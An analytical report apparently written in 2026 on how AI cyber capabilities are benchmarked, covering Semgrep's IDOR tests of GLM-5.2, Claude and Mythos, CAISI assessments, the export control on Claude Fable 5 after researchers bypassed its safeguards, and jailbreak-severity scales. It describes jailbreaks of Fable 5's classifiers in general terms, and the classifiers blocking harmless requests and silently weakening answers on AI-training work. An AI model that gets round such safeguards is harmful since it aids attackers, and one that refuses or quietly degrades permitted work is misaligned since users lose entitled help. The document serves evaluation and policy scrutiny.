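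Fort listed the main limits himself, and called his models' scores an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. Some people kept such qualifications. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that open-weight models could do a fair amount of what Mythos did "in a simplified preparation". Commenters in an online discussion headed *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* raised both the isolated code and the 12 false alarms. But Resilient Cyber's *The AI cyber capability curve* said that AISLE's research "demolishes" the argument that only frontier models pose this problem.

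## GLM-5.2 against Claude: different harnesses

On 22 June 2026, two months after testing AISLE's claim about small models, Semgrep published *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). It reported that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released six days earlier, beat Claude at finding one kind of security flaw. Just over a week later, news sites were announcing that China had caught up with Mythos, which Semgrep had named in its title but had not tested.

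### What Semgrep measured

The flaw is an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. Suppose a website shows a customer's invoice at an address ending in 1041. If the customer can change the number to 1042 and read a stranger's invoice, the site has an IDOR. The code is missing a check rather than containing a dangerous command that a scanner could look for, so a model has to work out who should be allowed to see what.

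Semgrep ran each model on real open-source applications and compared its reports with a list of known flaws. It ranked the models by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Semgrep's June ranking gave only F1, which combines precision and recall, so readers couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 raised few false alarms but missed many flaws, or the reverse. Suppose an application has 100 real flaws. One scanner reports 30, of which 24 are real, so its precision is 80% and its recall 24%. Another reports 225, of which 60 are real, so its precision is 27% and its recall 60%. Both have an F1 of 37%, but a small team with no time for false alarms would want the first, and someone who needs to catch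 as many flaws as possible would want the second.

| Model | Harness | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep Multimodal | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep Multimodal | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | Pydantic AI, prompt only | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (Semgrep's assumption) | 20% |

Four other open-weight models, in the same simple harness as GLM-5.2, scored between 17% and 23%.

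Semgrep Multimodal, the company's own product, lists every endpoint (each address where the application accepts requests) and points the model to the relevant code. The Pydantic AI harness gives the model only the code to browse and a prompt that describes the flaw and suggests how to search for it. GPT-5.5 scored three times as high in Semgrep's product as in the other harness, a bigger difference than that between any two models in the table.

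Semgrep warned that this was "not an apples-to-apples comparison" of the models, and that it rested on one task, one dataset and one run. But in the same passage it called GLM-5.2 the winner among models given the same minimal prompt and harness. That was wrong, because the Claude models had run in Claude Code. Semgrep also gave GLM-5.2's lead as seven points, though its lead over Opus 4.6 was two. The seven-point figure uses a Claude Code score of 32%, which isn't in the table and is close to the average of the two Claude rows.

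Semgrep's earlier figures suggest that Claude Code did not lower Claude's score. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), published ten days before, Opus 4.8 scored 21.4% with a guided prompt and no elaborate harness. GLM-5.2's lead would have been larger if Semgrep had used that figure.

### The same test, repeated

Semgrep has since published two comparisons in which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 had the same guided prompt.

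| Date of post | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same setup for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 39% | 28% (4.8/4.7) | No |
| 22 July | 34.5% | 34.3% | Yes |
| 14 August | 26.8% | 23.6% | Yes |

The July result in Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026) is a tie, but GLM-5.2's listed precision and recall give an F1 of 37%, so it may have been up to three points ahead. Both models had precision around 90% and recall below 25%, meaning that most of the vulnerabilities they flagged were real but they missed more than three quarters of those present.

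GLM-5.2's score fell 12 points between June and August. Z.ai can't alter copies that people have already downloaded, so the fall must be due to chance, scoring or the way a hosting company ran the model. Semgrep acknowledges in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) that IDOR detection results vary from run to run on any model. With a guided prompt each time, Opus 4.8 scored 21.4% in June, 34.3% in July and 23.6% in August, so a seven-point lead in a single run is well within that range.

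Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) gives some idea of how much results vary between runs. Semgrep ran each model five times on the hardest of its four codebases, which has 27 known IDORs. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each found 14% of them in an average run. Across all five runs combined, GLM-5.2 found 22% and Opus 4.8 found 15%, because Opus kept finding the same flaws while GLM-5.2 found different ones. A single run is therefore less informative about GLM-5.2 than about Opus. The harnesses still differed in this test, and 19 of the 27 flaws went undetected by all five models.

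The result may not extend to other kinds of flaw either. GLM-5.2's coverage over repeated runs fell from 22% to 5.6% when Semgrep had it search the same codebase for places where an attacker can trick a server into sending requests on their behalf.

The evidence supports a more modest claim, that GLM-5.2 is about as good as Opus 4.8 at spotting missing access checks. That still matters to anyone buying a scanner, since in August each real flaw cost $0.23 to find with GLM-5.2 and $1.04 with Opus 4.8.

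### How Claude became Mythos in the headlines

The first reports were close to Semgrep's findings. On 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Semgrep and another security company, Graphistry, had found GLM-5.2 "on par with leading U.S. models" in certain cyber tests. Axios didn't mention that the harnesses differed, but it didn't claim that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos.

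The Wall Street Journal made the comparison with Mythos the next day. According to ChinaTechNews's summary of its report, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), researchers told the newspaper that GLM-5.2 was on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, and that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could match Mythos with additional prompting. Like AISLE's hints, the extra prompting may do part of the bug-finding that made Mythos impressive. And if Opus 4.8 also matches Mythos in these scenarios, the scenarios may be too easy to distinguish the models, as was the FreeBSD function in which all eight of AISLE's models found the flaw.

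Later headlines dropped both qualifications. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) relayed the Journal's report on 29 June. A day later, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) said that China "has finally caught up with Mythos" but named no test. The Verge's headline, *China’s Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity*, attributed the claim to the developer, while the article's opening paragraph attributed it to "some researchers". According to CAISI, Z.ai had published no cyber benchmark results for GLM-5.2.

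Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, an article for the security site SecureWorld, then used Semgrep's numbers as evidence about Mythos. Sivesind wrote that Semgrep's tests and the Journal's reporting had "converged" on GLM-5.2 performing in roughly the same range as Mythos, then cited 39% for GLM-5.2 and 32–37% for Claude Code. Sivesind advised readers to be sceptical of the exact percentages, but the larger problem was that none of them measured Mythos.

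By then people were also using the claim to argue about policy. On 12 June the US government had cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had "matched or approached" leading American AI on the capability that justified the ban. Sivesind also thought GLM-5.2 showed that the restrictions were failing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*. He objected that the Journal had also repeated a Chinese security company's claim to have a tool comparable to Mythos, and asked why anyone would believe it.

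### Mythos takes the test

Semgrep first tested Mythos in August and reported the results in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). Mythos found 20 of 144 real IDORs, a recall of 13.9%, which ranked 15th of 17 configurations. Its precision was 80%, which ranked 5th. Semgrep reported that GLM-5.2 beat Mythos on both measures.

This ranking doesn't isolate the model any better than the June one did. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models had a prompt devoted to IDORs. Opus 4.8 also did poorly in Claude Security in the 12 June test, with a recall of 12.2%, compared with 43.5% in Semgrep's harness. Its recall was about the same with the guided prompt alone (12.6%), so Claude Security may not have held it back, but a harness built for this task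 clearly helped. Nobody has published a score for Mythos in such a harness. Semgrep acknowledges that it can't separate Mythos's performance from Claude Security's. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, and that Sol did worse than Mythos in the worst one.

The scoring differed too. Semgrep used an AI judge to match Mythos's reports with the known flaws and fixed rules to match everyone else's.

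The percentages also seem to be shares of different totals. If GLM-5.2's recall of 16.0% were a share of all 144 flaws, it would have found about 23. But Semgrep gives GLM-5.2's cost as $4.29 per run and $0.23 per real flaw, which implies about 19 flaws, and 19 correct reports out of 23 would match its published precision of 82.6%. If GLM-5.2 did find 19, that is one fewer than Mythos, and its recall looks higher because Semgrep divided by about 119 instead of 144. Claude Opus 5's recall was 58.8% in Semgrep's post of 14 August and 38.2% in its post of 25 August. Semgrep says the matching rule changed its numbers enough that it is rerunning the tests.

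It would be equally mistaken to conclude from the August table that Mythos is worse at security than a dozen cheaper models, or from the June table that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos.

### CAISI's assessment

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the US government released on 17 July, did include Mythos. It tested GLM-5.2 and the American models in one harness, on two sets of hacking tasks:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
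|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the percentage of steps it completes, from reaching the faulty code to running any program. CTF-Archive is a collection of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

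GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos on ExploitBench. CAISI combined these tests with older ones in a statistical model of ability and difficulty, and estimated that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was level with Claude Opus 4.6's. The UK's AISI reached the same conclusion about narrow cyber tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

This is compatible with GLM-5.2 tying Opus 4.8 on IDORs. Semgrep asked models to notice a missing check, while ExploitBench gives them the flaw's location and requires a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* says Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. A test of finding IDORs can't show whether another model has made the same advance.

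CAISI's configuration deserves a close look, because each setting could have favoured one side.

CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with their external filters off and their safeguards with the filters on. It left every model's trained refusals in place, including GLM-5.2's. In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 ran without an added filter, the way someone would run a downloaded copy.

In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a stated malicious purpose, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no such stated purpose. Refusals therefore probably lowered its ExploitBench score little or not at all. The American models may have refused some tasks even with their filters off. If so, the true gap in ability is wider than 36 points. An ordinary user could see a smaller gap or none, because the filters would be on.

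CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, using Z.ai's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. It used a compressed version, which appears to be the one Z.ai serves to customers. It checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two science and mathematics tests. CAISI is not a disinterested tester, since it belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, but these steps make it unlikely that a badly installed model explains the gap.

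For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai with instructions to format each response as an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the three tests, about level with the best models. Without the prompt it lost 5–10%, which was more than the differences between the models and would have put it last of the five on all three tests. Nobody knows whether a similar change of wording would have helped any of the models on ExploitBench.

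On most agent tasks, every model ran in the same basic harness, the ReAct agent from the testing software Inspect. It lets a model reason, use a tool, read the result and continue. For ExploitBench, CAISI adjusted this harness to match the benchmark's public version and allowed 300 messages per task. For CTF-Archive, it allowed a million weighted tokens. Text the model writes counts in full, but text it rereads counts at 2%, so that rereading earlier work doesn't by itself exhaust the budget on a long task.

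### One harness for all, or the best for each

If two models share a harness, with the same tools, instructions and budget, nobody can attribute the gap between them to one side's better software. A sponsor also can't spend months tuning its own model's harness while leaving the rival with a poor one.

But developers often train models with particular tools in mind, and a shared harness may suit some models better than others. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude and GPT swapped ranks when the shared harness changed. Semgrep's July results contain another reversal, even though each comparison used the same setup for both models. With the guided prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna had an F1 of 31.4%, three points behind Opus 4.8. In Semgrep Multimodal, Luna scored 61.6% and led by 17 points. CAISI notes that its scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably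 because of its prompt, harness and token budget.

The alternative is to run each model in the harness that suits it best. This is closer to what a capable attacker would do, but someone has to find the best harness first, and it is not always the developer's own. The security company Endor Labs gave Fable 5 the same 200 coding tasks in two harnesses. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that 59.8% of the model's solutions worked in Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 72.6% in Cursor, a rival product. The share that passed the security tests was 19% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor.

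The best harness for an open-weight model may be a competitor's. Semgrep says it can't run American companies' proprietary security harnesses on open-weight models. But noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai ran an earlier model, GLM-5.1, in Claude Code for the score it submitted to a public cyber leaderboard. Semgrep could probably have run GLM-5.2 in Claude Code too. Instead, its June test ran Claude in its maker's harness and GLM-5.2 in a basic one that nobody had chosen for it.

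A better harness doesn't necessarily help open models catch up. Semgrep ran one open-weight model, Kimi K3, both ways in July:

| Model | Guided prompt, F1 | Semgrep Multimodal, F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.9% | 61.7% | 22.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 44.8% | 10.5 points |
| Kimi K3 | 34.0% | 40.0% | 6.0 points |

Kimi K3 in the better harness beat both closed models in the plain one, so an attacker with an open model and good software can overtake one with a stronger model and poor software. When all three had the better harness, Kimi K3 fell further behind. These results cover one open model and one kind of flaw, in a harness whose makers had been developing it with American models, and other harnesses may produce a different pattern. Hacktron tested eight models in its own harness on the code of a customer-feedback application, and concluded in *Open weight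 models vs frontier models* that open-weight models narrowly trailed the best closed ones.

The choice of harness should depend on the decision the comparison will inform. A government that wants to know how much damage someone could do with GLM-5.2 needs its score in the best harness an attacker could build, whatever Claude scores. To find out whether GLM-5.2 has caught up with Mythos, it should run both in several shared harnesses, including at least one in which each model is known to do well. If the order stays the same in all of them, the harness is probably not responsible for it, but if the order changes, the testers have no grounds for ranking the models.

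CAISI used only one harness, so its results haven't passed that check. The nine-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on CTF-Archive could easily disappear in another harness. The choice of harness is much less likely to explain the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. To close it, GLM-5.2's score would have to rise by a factor of 2.7 while Mythos's stayed the same. GPT-5.5's score rose by that much in Semgrep's June table, but only when it moved to a harness built for the task, and Mythos could also run in a better harness.

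## The export control on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were offline when Semgrep published its first GLM-5.2 ranking ten days later. Anthropic responded to the ban by arguing that other models could already do what had worried the government. This was a claim of parity, like AISLE's earlier use of a comparison to argue that cheap models kept up with Anthropic's best.

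### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners. The directive arrived three days later and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

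On 26 June the government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. After they bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone, and that Amazon's reason for testing Fable 5 remained unclear. Amazon is an Anthropic partner and sells access to its models.

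### The government's reasons

The government has said little in public about why it acted. Its letter cited national security without giving details, and by 12 June Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. The think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) adds that the administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the bypass, and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and take the model offline. It also mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had broken through the safeguards.

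The roughly 100 security professionals who signed an open letter against the controls took the government's justification to be that Fable 5 offered a unique "uplift", meaning help that no other model could give. If that was the reason, a comparison with other models directly addresses it. But officials may instead have worried that a gap in the safeguards would eventually give the public everything Mythos 5 can do. Albergotti (2026) similarly wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if Mythos is that big a risk, Fable 5 potentially is too. A comparison limited to the flaws in Amazon's report can't show whether that worry was justified.

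Politics may also have influenced the order. In February the defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after talks about military use of its models broke down, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

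### When another model answers

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. When a classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

Opus 4.8 therefore handles a good deal of ordinary work. Pixee's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found in early tests that the service diverted routine incident response and forensics. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch. At launch, Anthropic also silently weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests for help with training advanced AI models. After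 complaints, it replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

For a tester, rerouting adds a second term to the earlier formula for an observed score:

$$S = (1 - b) \times p_F + b \times p_O$$

Here $b$ is the share of tasks that the classifiers block, $p_F$ is Fable 5's solve rate on the tasks that get through, and $p_O$ is Opus 4.8's solve rate on the blocked tasks. Suppose Fable 5 can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 can solve 50% of them. Suppose also that the classifiers block 60% of the tasks, and that the blocked tasks are no harder than the rest.

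| What the tester does | Score for "Fable 5" | Gap to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the classifiers | 80% | 30 points ahead |
| Credits every answer to Fable 5 | 62% | 12 points ahead |
| Scores blocked tasks as zero | 32% | 18 points behind |

If the classifiers blocked every task, the second tester would be comparing Opus 4.8 with itself and would find no difference. The 62% is a fair measure of what a customer gets, but not of Fable 5's ability.

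The test date also affects the comparison. To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic added a classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A programming score from July may therefore contain more of Opus 4.8's work than a score from the first three days in June.

### Anthropic's comparison

On the day of the directive, Anthropic described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration of the bypass as few, minor and already known. It said that other public models could find them too, without any bypass, and named GPT-5.5 as one model with the same level of capability. By 30 June, it had tested more models and named eight:

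| Model | Identified the same flaws | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not stated | Yes |

Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models. Kimi K2.7 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so an American export control can't keep foreigners from using it.

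If these results are right, the output in Amazon's report was not uniquely dangerous, because an attacker without Fable 5 could have found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration with a model still on sale. A comparison with available models is the right sort for a claim about marginal risk.

The results would be most convincing if every rival ran as the public gets it. Anthropic's first statement implies that they did, since it said that other models needed no bypass. The later post doesn't say whether the rivals' filters were on, and Anthropic can switch off the filters on its own models. The Record reported that "the same technique worked" against the other models, which would be a different finding, because a model that gives the answer to anyone who asks adds more to what attackers already have than one that gives it only after a bypass.

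The comparison can't show that the models are equally capable. All eight reproduced the demonstration, so the task lacks what drug statisticians call assay sensitivity, the ability to reveal a difference that exists. It can't separate Fable 5 from Haiku 4.5, just as AISLE's FreeBSD function couldn't separate the eight models that all found its flaw. Anthropic doesn't claim that the models are equal, and says in the same post that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. That claim is compatible with the shared result because it concerns the model's full ability, while the demonstration was an easy task.

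Finding the flaws may have separated the models better than reproducing the demonstration did. Anthropic wrote that "many" less capable models could find the flaws but that "every" model could reproduce the demonstration. Perhaps Haiku 4.5 and some of the others missed a few flaws. A count of the flaws each model found would have given readers some idea of how hard the task was.

The number of attempts is also missing. A model that succeeds at the demonstration 10% of the time has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The testers also knew which flaws they were looking for, as AISLE did in its first study.

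### What else the bypass might release

Anthropic's case that the bypass was minor rests on how it designed the classifiers. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for flaws. They also block similar requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A bypass that unblocks only requests in this margin allows work that Anthropic would rather have allowed anyway. A more serious bypass unlocks a specific harmful task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic classed every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

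Tests before launch give this some support. The US government, the UK's AISI and private firms helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak.

CNAS, however, cites a passage in Anthropic's own documentation reporting that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. A jailbreak that isn't universal can still help an attacker a good deal, so the absence of a universal one doesn't prove that every known bypass was harmless.

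A direct test would apply Amazon's bypass to harder tasks, on which the models are known to differ. ExploitBench is one candidate, because Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on it in CAISI's tests. If Fable 5 with the bypass matched Mythos Preview, the bypass would have released ability that the public couldn't get elsewhere. A score no higher than GPT-5.5's would support Anthropic. A score close to Opus 4.8's would need checking, because Opus 4.8 might have answered the blocked requests.

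Mythos 5 would make a good control in such a test because it is the same model with fewer safeguards. Bowen and colleagues had asked developers to test their models with and without safeguards, and Anthropic already had such a pair, or something close to it. Anthropic reported in its post that the bypass exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it gave no scores there from such a test.

### CAISI and the new filter

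Anthropic says the classifier it added before redeploying Fable 5 blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

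CAISI's verdict is about how hard the safeguards are to break, so it doesn't confirm that Kimi K2.7 or Haiku 4.5 can match the output in Amazon's report. The lifting of the controls doesn't confirm this either, because Anthropic had by then changed the product and promised the government earlier access to future models. CAISI also gave no figures with its verdict. Officials had reportedly told it in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, although its assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared in July.

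The new classifier does not change the model's abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still identify the flaws in Amazon's report, and that a filter tuned to one known technique does not address undiscovered ones.

The new classifier reroutes users who try Amazon's technique to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can identify the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, these users may get much the same answer. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the classifier does little to keep these flaws from an attacker, while programmers get more false alarms. It makes more sense as a precaution against someone extending the technique to work that only a Mythos-class model can do.

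### Who could check the comparison

Anthropic ran the comparison while its most advanced public model was off the market, so it had much to gain from a tie. By contrast, the sponsor of a drug trial usually gains when its own product wins. The task came from Amazon's report, so Anthropic could not have secured a tie by choosing an easy task. But it did choose which rivals to test, how many attempts to allow, and how closely answers had to match to count as the same.

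One outsider, Katie Moussouris, had read the Amazon paper; Anthropic had asked for her opinion of it. She founded the security company Luta Security, had helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work in an earlier set of export controls, and sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. People then carried out several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing repairs. This suggests that the task was fairly easy and that the model didn't do all of it. Moussouris also says that Amazon gave the same material to Mythos and Opus, so the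 original study had comparators, but she doesn't say how those models performed.

She reports no tests of other models, so her statement that rivals had almost all of Fable 5's capabilities, or soon would, is an expert's forecast rather than a measurement. She also predicted that the behaviour couldn't "meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block it, but false alarms increased, which supports her warning that a fix would make the model worse for defenders.

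The open letter isn't a replication either. It said that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi 2.7 could do similar code reviews. Its signatories knew the field well, but according to Moussouris, they hadn't read the paper.

Anthropic published the names of the models and the outcome, but not the harness, prompts, number of attempts or scoring rule, and it didn't identify the flaws. It had good reason to keep the bypass private, but the comparison didn't depend on the bypass if the rival models really needed none. Anthropic could have listed its settings and the flaws that were already public, and anyone with access to Kimi K2.7 could then have repeated that part of the test.

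The claim is still plausible, because AISLE and Semgrep had both found that ordinary models usually recognise a flaw when someone shows them the right piece of code. But outsiders can't judge how much help the weaker models needed.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft it published in July, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

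Four scores add up to the level:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain the technique more easily |

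Capability gain counts for more than the other three factors. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Based on Anthropic's own comparison, the bypass that led to the export control would probably score zero. The total is a minimum, so assessors can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it.

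Every use of the scale therefore begins with a comparison, which the July draft makes against the tools and information attackers already have at the time of the assessment. Its examples include scanners, public collections of exploits and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Anthropic's June outline had explicitly included other, weaker AI models. The draft uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to show how the baseline changes over time. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

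A baseline that changes with the models on the market is sensible for judging one jailbreak at a time. But an output that would have caused widespread alarm one year can count as informational the next, even if defenders haven't caught up. Wallace and colleagues saw the same weakness in judging releases by marginal risk.

The same comparison also affects what Fable 5 will do for ordinary users. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It treats searches for flaws that those models can find as low-risk, although it still blocks many of them as a precaution. When a rival model improves, some searches should move into the low-risk group.

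The draft doesn't specify a test configuration for the comparators, including their harness, token budget, number of attempts and whether their safeguards should be on. The configuration matters because Semgrep's models almost always missed the OpenBSD flaw when given the whole file and usually found it when given the isolated function. An assessor who gave existing models the whole file could conclude that the flaw was beyond their reach and count a jailbreak that revealed it as a real gain. If the assessor gave them only the function, the gain could fall to zero and the scoring would stop there. A developer that wants a low rating therefore has a reason to give its rivals' models generous help, whereas it has the opposite incentive when advertising.

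CNAS proposes that the government do this work instead, with CAISI and the National Security Agency reproducing each reported jailbreak, testing it on models from across the industry and judging its severity. A government process might be no easier for outsiders to check. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House decided not to release its own framework for evaluating frontier models.

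In November, the Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by leading AI companies, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) likens it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. The Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so the rating still depends partly on a comparison with what attackers can already do.

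## DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3: developers' tables against outside tests

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a table of the model's scores beside those of rival models. The company chooses the benchmarks and the rivals, and it knows how its model scored before it decides what to publish. DeepSeek published such a table for V4 Pro, which came out on 24 April 2026, and CAISI then tested the model on benchmarks of its own.

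CAISI wrote that, according to DeepSeek's table, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI's own results, published on 1 May, put V4 level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts V4 three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning; DeepSeek never claimed a lag of two months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The developer's and the government agency's estimates were therefore closer than "two months against eight" suggests.

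### What each table left out

DeepSeek's main table has 22 rows on knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents and agent tasks such as web research. It has no row for hacking or for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. V4 did badly on both when CAISI tested it. It also did badly on PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language.

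| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
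| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

Only GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified appear in both tables. DeepSeek and CAISI both scored V4 at 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. So the two testers differed mostly in which tests they used, and very little in the scores they gave V4 on the same test.

The choice of rival also widens the apparent gap. DeepSeek's table includes Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.5. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive and 34 on PortBench, but it trails Opus 4.6 by only 14 and 16.

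Some of the difference comes from private tests. A developer can train on public benchmark questions, by accident or on purpose, and a private test removes that advantage. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found open models about four to six months behind the best closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. It warns that testers who protect private questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can subtly degrade the models. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 on its own servers.

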